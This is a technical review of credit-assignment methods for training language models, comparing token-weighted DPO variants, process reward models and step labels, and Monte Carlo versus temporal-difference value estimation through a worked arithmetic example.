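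*Se-DPO* calibrates scores by confidence. A large score counts for less where the reference model was uncertain, because small changes in the policy produce noisier scores there. In support, the paper reports a rank correlation of 0.86 between a token's entropy and how much its score fluctuated over the second half of training. Tokens that ended up with high weights did not have especially unstable scores, so the small network doesn't appear to be amplifying noise.

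Calibration deals with scores that fluctuate, but Policy B's mistake could be stable, and calibration may even make it worse. The reference model writes "42" 73% of the time and "41" otherwise, but once it has written "41" it produces the usual ending 90% of the time. It is therefore less certain at the multiplication than at the ending, so dividing by entropy would move weight away from the step that should get it. This could be a general problem, since a model is often uncertain where it might go wrong.

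The small network learns from the same preference loss as the policy, so its training doesn't provide an independent check either. It lowers that loss by widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. It gets no examples of correctly located errors, and it isn't trained to reduce noise in the way the formula assumes.

*Se-DPO* updates its weights during training and presents the ability to correct early mistakes as its main advantage. But only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by weight early on were still there at the end, so if the final weights are right, much of the early training concentrated on the wrong tokens. The paper's fixed-weight comparison is also a rather weak baseline, because it freezes the weights at the end of the warm-up, when the scores have barely moved from zero. TGDPO is a fairer comparison because its fixed weights come from a completed training run,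 and there the results depend on the model.

### Attention from a judge

Huang and colleagues avoid this feedback loop by computing the weights before training. They show the reference model both responses and ask it to name the better one with a single letter. Attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the model's computation at the current position. The method records the attention from that letter to each token of the two responses, using only the last layer and averaging over the attention heads. The model judges each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, to reduce any bias towards the first or second.

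The method then rescales the weights to average 1 within each response. It also resets the first token's weight to the average, because models tend to attend heavily to opening tokens regardless of their content. Training then uses the weighted loss as usual. Beyond the training itself, the method requires two extra passes through the model for each pair.

The heaviest tokens are at least plausible choices. For a model with only basic instruction training, seven of the top ten in each kind of response were words such as "True", "No" and "Positive". For a more fully trained model, the heaviest tokens also included fragments of negations, such as "doesn". If a question has a one-word answer, that word should get the credit. In a longer solution, a judge might attend mostly to the conclusion, because a wrong result is easiest to see there. It could reject the arithmetic response based on "101",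 even though the error is at "41". If the judge doesn't detect the multiplication error, there is no particular reason to expect it to attend to that step.

With the more fully trained model, the method beat DPO by 58.3% to 44.7% on AlpacaEval and by 7.19 to 6.73 on MT-Bench, but lost narrowly on Arena-Hard, 52.1% to 54.0%. With the other model, it was well ahead of DPO on Arena-Hard and about level on MT-Bench. Huang and colleagues also tested OTPO, which did better than DPO on some measures and worse on others, and TDPO, which did worse on all. However, DPO had the advantage of settings tuned in earlier work, which OTPO and TDPO did not.

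### Matching segments from different responses

Other methods divide responses into larger segments, which are easier for a judge to score. In 2D-DPO, GPT-4 scores each sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, and Li and colleagues combine the scores in a weighted average. They then select the best sentences from the chosen response and the worst from the rejected one, taking as many from each as there are sentences in the shorter response. They pair the best chosen sentence with the worst rejected one, the second best with the second worst, and so on, and apply a separate DPO-style loss to each pair.

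These pairs differ from step pairs because the two sentences follow different prefixes. Suppose the method matches "60 + 42 = 102" from a correct response with "7 × 6 = 41" from the wrong one. The two sentences don't compete for probability, because one comes after "7 × 6 = 42" and the other after "10 × 6 = 60". In a step pair, raising the probability of "42" necessarily takes probability from the alternatives, including "41". Here, training can lower the loss by making the correct addition slightly more likely while leaving the multiplication error as likely as before. The values of the two prefixes also don't cancel, so a sentence may score higher because of the prefix it follows.

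The weights in Li and colleagues' published code also conflict with their aim, which is for training to push hardest against the worst sentences of a rejected response. A sentence with the lowest possible score gets a weight of 1 and one with the highest gets 2, in both chosen and rejected responses, and later rescaling keeps this ratio. Training therefore pushes hardest against the best of the selected sentences in a rejected response. This may partly explain the small gains. On Arena-Hard, 2D-DPO beat DPO by 30.3% to 29.4% with one model and 27.0% to 25.9% with another, differences well within the margin of error of about two points.

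A smaller study did not reproduce even this advantage. Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the same data and report a win rate of 58.9% for DPO and 43.3% for 2D-DPO. Adding noise to the sentence scores reduced 2D-DPO's win rate to 37.2%. But they trained the model on clean scores and added the noise only at evaluation, so the drop must reflect how they calculated the win rate rather than worse training. For the same reason, I'd put little weight on the comparison with DPO.

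HiPO matches segments by role instead of rank. Kachroo, Caraeni and colleagues (2026), in *HiPO*, had GPT-4.1 rewrite answers from a mathematics forum into a restated question, a series of reasoning steps and a final answer. The total loss is a weighted sum of four DPO losses, one for each part and one for the whole response:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\text{question}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{question}} + w_{\text{reasoning}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning}} + w_{\text{answer}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + w_{\text{whole}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{whole}}$$

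The restated questions share a prefix because both come first, but the later parts don't. The method also assumes that every part of the preferred response is better than its counterpart, so a rejected response with a good restatement and one arithmetic slip is penalized for both. HiPO's separate losses strengthen this effect. In ordinary DPO, the training pressure on all parts fades once one part creates a large enough gap between the responses. In HiPO, each part remains under pressure until it shows a gap of its own, whether or not it affected the preference.

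With one combination of weights, HiPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 76.2% to 90.1%, compared with 77.8% for DPO. But the DPO model trained on the original forum answers, while the HiPO model trained on versions rewritten by GPT-4.1. The experiment therefore can't show how much of HiPO's larger gain came from clearer text, the new format or better credit assignment.

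Training on one part at a time is more informative. Training on only the final answers lowered average accuracy by 6.3 points for Qwen and 2.1 for a Llama model. Training on only the restated questions raised it by 4.5 points for Qwen but lowered it by 2.0 for Llama. Restating a problem is unlikely to deserve most of the credit for solving it. Qwen more likely improved because it learned to clarify a question before answering, which is useful but has little to do with locating errors.

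### Reward models for segments

Reward models can also score a response segment by segment. Unlike weighting methods, they can give a bad segment a negative score even when the whole response won. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) start a new segment wherever the entropy of the next token exceeds a threshold, on the theory that words within a phrase are easier to predict than the start of the next one. They train a reward model to score each segment so that the average score predicts the ordinary whole-response label. They then train the policy by reinforcement learning, dividing each segment's reward equally among its tokens.

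The labels still constrain only the combined score, so the ambiguity from the previous section remains. The reward model has to learn which segments matter from patterns across many pairs. Averaging also builds in an assumption about how parts combine. Nine segments scored +1 and one scored −1 average 0.8, which might be fair for travel advice but not for a calculation in which the bad segment makes the answer wrong. Yin and colleagues chose the average after examining their conversational data, and they recommend choosing the rule separately for each task. They report competitive results on the same three benchmarks.

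### Do the weights land on the right text?

A direct test would measure how much of the weight falls on known errors in responses. Li and colleagues come closest, having had five people check GPT-4's marks on 500 items. A majority accepted between 85% and 99% of the marks, depending on the criterion. This supports the accuracy of the marks, but doesn't test how the loss uses them. *Se-DPO* describes a few sample responses in which variable names in code got more weight than comment markers, and line breaks in poetry sometimes got extra weight. These weights seem sensible, but the samples contain no known errors to compare them with. The evidence for TGDPO, attention weighting and HiPO is mainly benchmark results.

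Those results may not depend much on which tokens get the weight. When Huang and colleagues left out their correction for the first token, that token received about 8% of a response's total weight, although it is usually part of an opening phrase. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard results changed by about a point or less, and MT-Bench fell from 7.19 to 6.93. They also found that attention from the first layer worked better than attention from the middle layers. The first layer has done almost none of the processing needed to compare two answers, so it is hard to see how its attention could identify the decisive tokens.

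TGDPO shows a similar pattern. Its weights were computed from two DPO models with AlpacaEval win rates of 34.8% and 41.7%, and the resulting TGDPO models scored 42.8% and 43.9% and tied on Arena-Hard. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as robustness to the quality of the token rewards. It could also mean that much of the benefit comes from uneven weights, whichever tokens they favor, for instance because the loss then falls sooner and the policy drifts less. Randomly shuffling each response's weights among its tokens would help distinguish these explanations. If shuffled weights did as well, the gains would not depend on which tokens got credit.

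An even simpler method, cutting off the ends of responses, also does well. In *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025), Qi and colleagues trained reward models and DPO models on truncated responses from several preference data sets. Keeping the first half or less worked about as well as keeping the whole response, and sometimes better. In terms of the weighted loss, truncation gives every early token a weight of 1 and every later token a weight of 0, regardless of content. Any method meant to find the important tokens should at least beat it.

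The result suggests that much of the usable signal in these data sets appears early, perhaps in the tone, the format or the decision to answer at all. But the early text didn't necessarily cause the preference. The label describes the full response, and a good opening may only be a sign that the same writer also wrote a good ending. Truncation also fails when the responses differ only later. If we cut both arithmetic responses after "10 × 6 = 60", they become identical and the model learns nothing from the pair.

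## Can people or models point to the faulty step?

To edit a faulty response, a person or a model first has to find the error. If one line reads "7 × 6 = 41" and the next is an addition, they have to pick out the multiplication and not the addition. Most of the evidence on how well they do this comes from process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of a response, whereas outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result.

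### How people label steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it contained something false, or if the solution could no longer succeed without undoing it. Every step before that one got the label "correct", and that step and every later one got "incorrect". This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. In our arithmetic example, the labels would be correct, incorrect, incorrect, even though 60 + 41 is 101.

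Annotators often disagreed about whether there was a mistake at all. To evaluate their models, Uesato and colleagues had two people check solutions that had reached the right answer. For one model, at least one person found an error in 31.7% of these solutions, but both did in only 7.9%. These solutions are hard to judge because a mistake that doesn't change the final answer may be minor or debatable.

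*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) collected far more labels on harder problems, using solutions written by a version of GPT-4. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative otherwise. They knew the right answer but didn't see a reference solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards its method. Before starting, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of test problems. The data set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had wrong answers but that their best model at the time rated highly, because training on obvious errors would have improved it little.

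Labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative. This took about as much work as judging a whole solution, since a labeller without an answer key has to find the first mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong. It also made the comparison with outcome supervision simpler, because the step labels added only the location of that mistake. The drawback is that the data contain no judgments of the steps after the first error.

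### Training and using a process reward model

A process reward model scores each step of a response. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to predict the human label after the last token of each step, which is ordinary next-token prediction with the labels as the tokens. To compare solutions, they multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct. Scores of 0.98, 0.10 and 0.60 for our three steps would give 0.06. Taking the lowest score instead would give 0.10. Multiplication slightly favours short solutions, since five steps at 0.97 give 0.86 but twenty give 0.54. The choice made little difference in practice, as picking the best of 1,860 solutions per problem by product solved 78.2% of the test problems and picking by minimum solved 77.6%.

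In the earlier study by Uesato and colleagues, step labels made little difference to final answers. When a reward model chose among 96 solutions, the final answer was wrong 14.8% of the time if the model was trained on outcome labels and 14.1% if it was trained on step labels. The outcome-trained model's step scores even agreed more with the human step labels than with the outcome labels used in its training. So on easy problems, a model can learn quite a lot about where the errors are from final answers.

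Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for step labels. On recent science and mathematics exams, choosing the best of 100 solutions with a reward model trained on step labels gave 72.9% accuracy, compared with 63.8% for one trained on outcome labels. Because the two reward models had learned from different solutions, the researchers also ran a controlled comparison in which their large process reward model labelled identical data for smaller models. Step labels gave better results at every data size. The researchers suggest that Uesato and colleagues saw little difference because they had collected too few step labels.

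These experiments show that step labels help rank finished solutions, which is a different task from assigning credit. The way of clearing fractions in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* would get a positive label in these experiments because it is valid, even though it is less reliable.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with an automatic test. After each step, a model called the completer writes several continuations, and software checks whether each one reaches the correct final answer. The "hard" rule counts a step as good if at least one continuation does, while the "soft" rule scores the step by the fraction that do.

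The hard rule can mislabel steps in both directions. A model sometimes recovers from an error, so one lucky continuation gives a bad step a good label. It also often fails after a correct step, especially on a difficult problem. The chance of a "good" label depends on the number of continuations:

| Step | Value after the step | 4 continuations | 8 continuations | 64 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
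| "7 × 6 = 41" | 0.05 | 19% | 34% | 96% |
| A correct step in a problem the model rarely solves | 0.10 | 34% | 57% | 99.9% |

Sampling more continuations makes a correct step more likely to be labeled correct, but it also does this for a faulty step. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they compared the labels with their own judgments of 160 steps. The hard rule agreed with their judgments 86% of the time with four continuations, and less often with more.

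The soft rule doesn't have this problem. With enough continuations, its score approaches the prefix's value when the completer continues it, so an error the completer usually recovers from rightly gets a high score. But the score still doesn't measure the step's own credit. After "41", even a sensible next step gets a low score because the earlier error has already lowered the prefix's value.

The labels were good enough to be useful. Reinforcement learning with Math-Shepherd's step scores raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when an outcome reward model provided the scores. A reward model trained on the automatic labels also ranked solutions to competition problems better than one trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Math-Shepherd having four times as much data, written by models more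 like the ones they were testing.

### How often do models find the first error?

ProcessBench, the benchmark on which DPO's token scores did poorly, directly tests whether models can point to the faulty step. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model that always answers "no error" scores zero.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) covers only the first half of the task. Two general-purpose models read 200 flawed solutions from each subset and named the first wrong step:

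| Problems | Best score from position alone | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Mistral Small, 24 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school | 19.3% | 52.0% | 48.5% |
| Competition | 18.9% | 38.0% | 33.0% |
| Olympiad-level (Omni-MATH) | 22.5% | 33.0% | 32.0% |

Both models did better than guessing, but on the hardest problems they missed the first error about two-thirds of the time. They are small and well behind the best models of 2026, so these figures don't show the limits of current AI.

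Specialized training helps models find the faulty step. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, tested a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with wrong final answers. They took the first step scoring below 0.8 as the error. The chosen step was correct in 63.2% of cases, too early in 25.0% and too late in 7.3%. In the other 4.5%, no step scored below the threshold. They chose the threshold on the same data, but thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8 all identified the correct step in 61% to 64% of cases.

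Good step labels still seem to matter. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the best overall ProcessBench score came from a model trained with additional large-scale process supervision, while a model trained on automatic pseudo-labels scored very low. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a method that needs no step labels and improves F1 by 8 to 14 points over a language-model judge. The paper also reports that detecting errors is generally harder than recognizing correct solutions.

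The effect of flagging the wrong step depends on whether that step comes before or after the real error. If a model flags "10 × 6 = 60", which is too early, a step pair built there will teach the policy to avoid a correct line. A forked pair that starts there includes the real error, but it also covers text that needed no change. If the model flags "60 + 41 = 101", which is too late, the multiplication error stays in the shared prefix, where the pair can't penalize it.

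### Rewarding the text before the first error

Liu and colleagues built a training method, VPPO (verifiable prefix policy optimization), that uses the location of the first error. It modifies GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to the same question and training favours those that score above the group's average. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit. VPPO splits each wrong response at the first error. Text before the split gets a score of 0.5, text after it gets 0, and correct responses get 1 throughout. VPPO then subtracts the group's average. To calculate that average, it weights each response's score by how much of the response came before the error.

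Suppose the model writes ten responses, every wrong one is our arithmetic example, and its three steps are equally long. The training signal would be:

| Group | Correct responses | "10 × 6 = 60." in wrong responses | The rest of the wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 correct, 3 wrong | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 1 correct, 9 wrong | +0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| All wrong | none | +0.33 | −0.17 |

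The good opening gets a reward on a hard question, but on an easy one it still gets a penalty, though a smaller one. For an instruction-tuned model, Liu and colleagues therefore replaced negative signals on good openings with zero. When every response is wrong, ordinary GRPO has no training signal because all the scores are equal, but VPPO still has one.

VPPO gives all the text after the split the same penalty, so the addition is penalized as much as the multiplication error, although their credits were −0.05 and −0.67 respectively. If the split is placed too early, the correct steps after it are penalized too. Liu and colleagues consider an early split harmless because the reward then goes only to correct steps, and it is harmless compared with ordinary GRPO.

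Rewarding everything before the error also taught the model to break its work into many tiny steps, which moved more text into the rewarded part. Liu and colleagues reduced this by withholding the reward from a question-length stretch of text just before the error.

Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, VPPO beat GRPO on three models, by 35.4% to 33.7%, 38.0% to 36.6% and 44.8% to 42.9%. A method that added the average step score to each response's reward did worse than GRPO on all three. This suggests that applying the step information to particular tokens helps. However, part of VPPO's gain may come from learning from problems where every response is wrong, which doesn't require locating errors very precisely.

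Liu and colleagues also argue that wrong responses often have valuable openings. Of 3,000 wrong responses, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct openings made up 34% of the steps on average. For 8 of 30 competition questions, the model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the opening of a failed attempt. However, with 32 continuations from each opening, a question could get up to 1,024 attempts instead of 32, so some of these successes may be due to luck.

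One way to locate a fault without a process reward model is to check the answers a model states along the way. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies responses that reach the right answer, keep going and end with a wrong one. Its method, DASH, splits a response wherever it states an answer, then rewards segments that end in the right answer and penalizes those that end in a wrong one. DASH works only if the response states intermediate answers that software can check.

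Adding DASH to GRPO raised average accuracy from 57.0% to 57.5%, and adding it to a variant of GRPO raised accuracy from 58.1% to 59.5%. Besides assigning credit to segments, DASH gives a partial reward to the whole response when it reaches a correct answer and then loses it. Without that partial reward, accuracy fell to 54.6%, below ordinary GRPO, so the segment-level credit alone doesn't explain the gain.

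### Faults without a single location

The first-error convention works best when a single mistake makes an otherwise good response wrong. Suppose our example began with "10 × 6 = 70" and still contained "7 × 6 = 41". Correcting only the first line would leave the answer wrong, so a spliced pair would show no improvement in the result even though the edit is right. *GPRM* (2026) describes PRMBench, a benchmark in which models must find every wrong step, not only the first.

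A fault may also become visible well after its cause. *OpenClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents carrying out tasks, has annotators trace a failure back to its origin. If a tool fails because the agent made an unsupported assumption several steps earlier, they should mark the assumption. They look for the earliest point where intervening could plausibly have prevented the failure, which is close to where an edit would be most useful.

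Some failures contain no false step. In the first phase of their project, Lightman and colleagues had labellers rate several alternative next steps at each point. The solution then continued from a random step rated positive, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable statements that made hardly any progress.

In prose, the fault may also be missing information, which leaves no span in the answer to mark. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark spans by type of error in answers to factual questions. Because people rarely agreed on the exact boundaries, the researchers converted the marks into labels for larger units. Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text counted against part of a sentence, and false or unverifiable claims counted against a whole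 sentence. Missing information could count only against the entire answer, although annotators could point to the missing facts in the source passages.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of three types of error and used all three in reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred the resulting model to one trained on ordinary preferences in 30.5% of cases, preferred the ordinary one in 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties. Better labels may explain part of the difference. The reward models for specific errors were correct about 70% to 78% of the time on their own tasks, while the one trained on overall preferences picked the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time.

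Another of their experiments isolates the effect of location better. To make a model less toxic, they used the same toxicity classifier either to score the finished text or to reward each sentence by how much it changed the score. The sentence rewards add up to the score of the finished text, apart from a constant that depends on the prompt, so the two methods differ only in where they place the reward. Average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. The texts were very short, at most 48 tokens, but this is good evidence that putting the reward in the right place can help.

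Feedback on spans can make omissions worse unless something counteracts this effect, because saying less is an easy way to avoid errors. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward for completeness, answers became shorter and left out more relevant information. Giving more weight to the penalty for irrelevance had a similar effect.

An omission can be roughly located by where the value falls. The value may stay high while the model is still writing, because it can still add the missing fact. It falls when the model passes the point where it would normally have included the fact, or when it ends the response. A suitable step pair would therefore compare stopping with continuing, and there would be no faulty sentence to replace.

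### Are step labels necessary?

If outcome labels were enough to learn everything that matters, pointing to the faulty step would be a convenience. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a result in this direction. Suppose each response has $H$ steps, and each step has a true reward. Process supervision reveals every step's reward, while outcome supervision reveals only the total. From $n$ responses with known totals, we fit a reward function $\hat r$ by least squares, choosing step rewards whose sums come as close as possible to the totals. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, any policy $\pi$ satisfies

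$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected reward, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate from the fitted rewards, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions under consideration. The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant". $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over every step, situation and action, between the probability that $\pi$ reaches that situation and action and the probability that the policy that wrote the data does.

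The theorem assumes that the responses are independent samples from one policy, that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards and lies between 0 and 1, and that $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward function. If $C$ is also moderate for every policy we might choose, we can fill in the missing step rewards and run any algorithm designed for process supervision. The extra error grows only polynomially with $H$. Earlier theory had suggested that outcome supervision needs good coverage of complete responses, which can be exponentially harder to get.

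The theorem guarantees accurate totals for whole policies, but the individual step rewards could still be wrong, so it doesn't show that outcome labels can locate errors. Its definition of process supervision is also narrower than the usual one. In our arithmetic example, every step's reward is zero except possibly the last, so revealing all the rewards gives no more information than the final result. A teacher's judgment that "41" is wrong is extra information that the theorem doesn't cover.

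Coverage is a serious obstacle in text. If the situation is the whole prefix, the only way to reach the last token of a given response is to write everything before it, so $C$ still has to cover complete responses. A policy that makes each of 100 tokens in one response 10% more likely already has a $C$ of at least 13,800. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee then requires an enormous amount of data. Treating prefixes with the same meaning as one situation could make $C$ much smaller.

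Jia and colleagues also prove that any policy's advantage can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best, but that using the value after each step as the reward can mislead. Advantages sum to the final reward minus the starting value, so padding can't increase the total. If we rewarded the value, a model could write "42", reach a value of 0.97, and receive another 0.97 for each harmless sentence it added.

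Two results from 2026 describe settings in which outcome supervision is exponentially harder. Liu and colleagues analyse a tree of reasoning steps in which correct paths are rare. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, learning from final answers takes at least $2^H/H$ samples for $H$ steps, while learning from their reward for correct openings takes at most about $H$. For 20 steps, these bounds are roughly 52,000 and 20 samples. The policy almost never finds a correct path by itself, so coverage is poor and the result doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues.

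Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, argues that the evidence about an early step fades as more steps follow it. Different beginnings can lead to similar situations later, which makes the final result less informative about the beginning. In this model, each later step multiplies the signal by a factor $\eta$ below 1. With $n$ results and an initial signal strength $\Delta^2$, we can judge steps up to a distance of about

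$$\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

from the end. With 10,000 results, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.85$, this is about 47 steps. A hundred times as much data would add only 28 more. Emadi notes that Jia and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here because $C$ grows exponentially with the number of steps.

How much this matters for credit depends on why the signal fades. A fatal error keeps its effect to the end, so final results can still reveal it. If a model usually recovers from an early error, the error barely changes the chance of success, so its signal and its credit are both small. Missing one such step does little harm, but the losses could add up over a long response. Step labels are still necessary if every line has to be valid, as in a proof. Emadi gives the example of a 100-step argument in which each step has a 99% chance of being correct. On average 99 steps are right, but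 the whole argument is valid only 37% of the time.

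## How do sampled continuations and temporal-difference learning measure a segment's contribution?

The arithmetic example used illustrative values. For a real response, we have to estimate the policy's chance of success before and after each segment. We can have the policy finish the response many times from each point and count the successes, or train a model to predict the result from an unfinished response. Either method can be right on average and still give a wrong estimate for a particular segment.

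### Averaging sampled continuations

Monte Carlo estimation uses the average of random samples. Much as in Math-Shepherd's soft rule, the estimated value of a prefix is the average score of $K$ continuations, here written by the policy itself. Repeating this after the segment and subtracting, as the Phi-4 developers did for single tokens, gives the segment's estimated credit:

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k, \qquad \hat A(s,a) = \hat V(s+a) - \hat V(s)$$

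The estimate has no systematic error, because the continuations come from the policy whose value we want to know. It does have random error. With a reward of 1 or 0, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V(s)\,(1-V(s)) + V(s+a)\,(1-V(s+a))}{K}}$$

For the response that ends in 101, this gives:

| Step | True credit | Standard error with 16 continuations per prefix | Continuations per prefix for the credit to be twice the standard error |
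|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 6 = 60. | +0.02 | 0.16 | about 4,100 |
| 7 × 6 = 41. | −0.67 | 0.12 | 3 |
| 60 + 41 = 101. | −0.05 | 0.05 | 76 |

Sixteen continuations are plenty to find the multiplication error. For the first step, the estimated credit would be positive about 47% of the time, negative about 37%, and zero otherwise. A wrong sign on such a small credit does little harm by itself, but the typical error is eight times the true credit. In a long response where most steps hardly matter, much of the estimated credit could be noise.

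Continuing from a prefix can also be inexact. As a model writes, it stores intermediate computations for each token. Feeding the text back in recomputes them, and small rounding differences can change what the model writes next. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) compared credit estimates made after re-feeding with estimates made after resuming from the stored computations. With four continuations, the two estimates disagreed in 33.8% of cases, but repeating the stored-computation procedure also changed its result in 15.1%. The sign of the estimate reversed in 3.9% and 1.1% of cases, respectively. The disagreement disappeared in a smaller test with software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on how the computer groups the calculations.

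### Learning from later predictions

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, trains a model called a critic to predict the value of any prefix. The critic doesn't have to wait for the final result. It adjusts each prediction towards its own next prediction, which is known as bootstrapping. The TD error is the gap between the two, plus any reward received in between:

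$$\delta_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

Suppose the critic predicts 0.72 after "10 × 6 = 60." and 0.05 after "7 × 6 = 41." The TD error is the difference, −0.67, and training lowers the earlier prediction by a small fraction of it. When the policy writes "42" instead, the error is +0.25 and training raises the earlier prediction. These adjustments cancel out on average when the earlier prediction equals the average of the predictions that follow it, as a true value would.

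If the critic is accurate, the TD error of a segment is its credit. Like the credits in the original example, the TD errors over a response add up to the final result minus the starting value:

$$\sum_t \delta_t = R - \hat V(\text{prompt})$$

The TD errors in the example sum to −0.70 whenever the starting prediction is 0.70, however bad the later predictions are. A critic that missed the multiplication error might predict 0.70, 0.72 and 0.70 before the result of 0. The three TD errors would then be +0.02, −0.02 and −0.70, and the addition would get nearly all the blame. We therefore can't use the total to check whether the credit is in the right place.

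Bootstrapping reduces variance. From the prompt, the final result is either 0 or 1, while the prediction after the first step might nearly always be close to 0.70. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Sutton's demonstration on a random walk between five positions, where TD learning found accurate values with less data than Monte Carlo estimation. But bootstrapping also introduces bias, because errors in later predictions spread to earlier ones. Sampling more continuations reduces random error, but more data reduces this bias only if the critic's predictions improve.

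Generalized advantage estimation combines the two approaches. As *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) sets out, it credits a segment with its own TD error plus all later ones, shrinking each by a further factor of $\lambda$:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Even with a perfect critic, the choice of $\lambda$ has a large effect on the credit within a single response:

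| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 6 = 60. | +0.02 | −0.33 | −0.70 |
| 7 × 6 = 41. | −0.67 | −0.70 | −0.72 |
| 60 + 41 = 101. | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

At $\lambda = 1$, each step's credit is the final result minus the value before the step, so the harmless first step gets almost as much blame as the error. This misplaced blame averages out over many responses. Responses that begin with "10 × 6 = 60" succeed 72% of the time, so the step's average credit is 0.72 − 0.70 = +0.02.

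*Le Critique* (2026) recommends against low values of $\lambda$ for language models because they rely too heavily on the critic, and it uses $\lambda = 1$ throughout. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most methods for training language models use complete results and do no bootstrapping. This can work for training because reinforcement learning averages over many responses, but it would be a poor way to choose which step of a particular response to edit.

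### VinePPO replaces the critic

PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a critic alongside the policy. In VinePPO, Kazemnejad and colleagues kept PPO's settings but replaced the critic with Monte Carlo estimates. They split each solution into reasoning steps, sampled nine continuations from each boundary, and gave every token in a step the same credit. They used the continuations only to estimate values and didn't train the policy on them.

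To measure the critic's accuracy, they estimated reference values from 256 continuations per prefix. The critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the reference at most 65% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for VinePPO. VinePPO's accurate estimates must be mainly for prefixes whose outcome was nearly settled. If the true value is 0.5, nine continuations can't give an estimate within 0.05 of it, because the closest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9.

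The more relevant test for credit assignment was choosing the best of five possible next steps from the same prefix, and the critic did little better than chance at this for most of training. Yet it looked well trained by a standard measure, because it explained 70% to 90% of the variance in results. A critic could probably achieve that by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help compare two steps in the same solution. Its errors also grew later in the solutions, where the text was less like the training data.

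VinePPO outperformed PPO and two methods that assign a single credit to each whole response, on both grade-school and competition problems. Sampling made each round of training up to five times slower for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as slow for a 7-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds with the larger. The comparison with PPO changed only the value estimates, so it is good evidence that better credit assignment can improve training.

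### Where to cut a response

VinePPO cuts solutions at natural boundaries such as line breaks. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead places cuts according to the policy's uncertainty. It marks every token whose probability was below a threshold when the policy generated it, and ends a segment after every five marked tokens. The reasoning is that a long run of near-certain tokens is unlikely to change the value, so estimating the value again would waste samples. In the arithmetic example, "41" had a probability of 27%, so any threshold above that would mark it.

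The method then estimates credit from nine continuations at each boundary. It applies that credit only to the marked tokens, leaving the near-certain ones out of the reward part of the loss. The results for the 1.1-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems separate the effects of these two steps. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit.

| | All tokens | Marked tokens only |
|---|---|---|
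| Whole-response credit (GRPO) | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| Segment credit | 55.0% | 56.7% |

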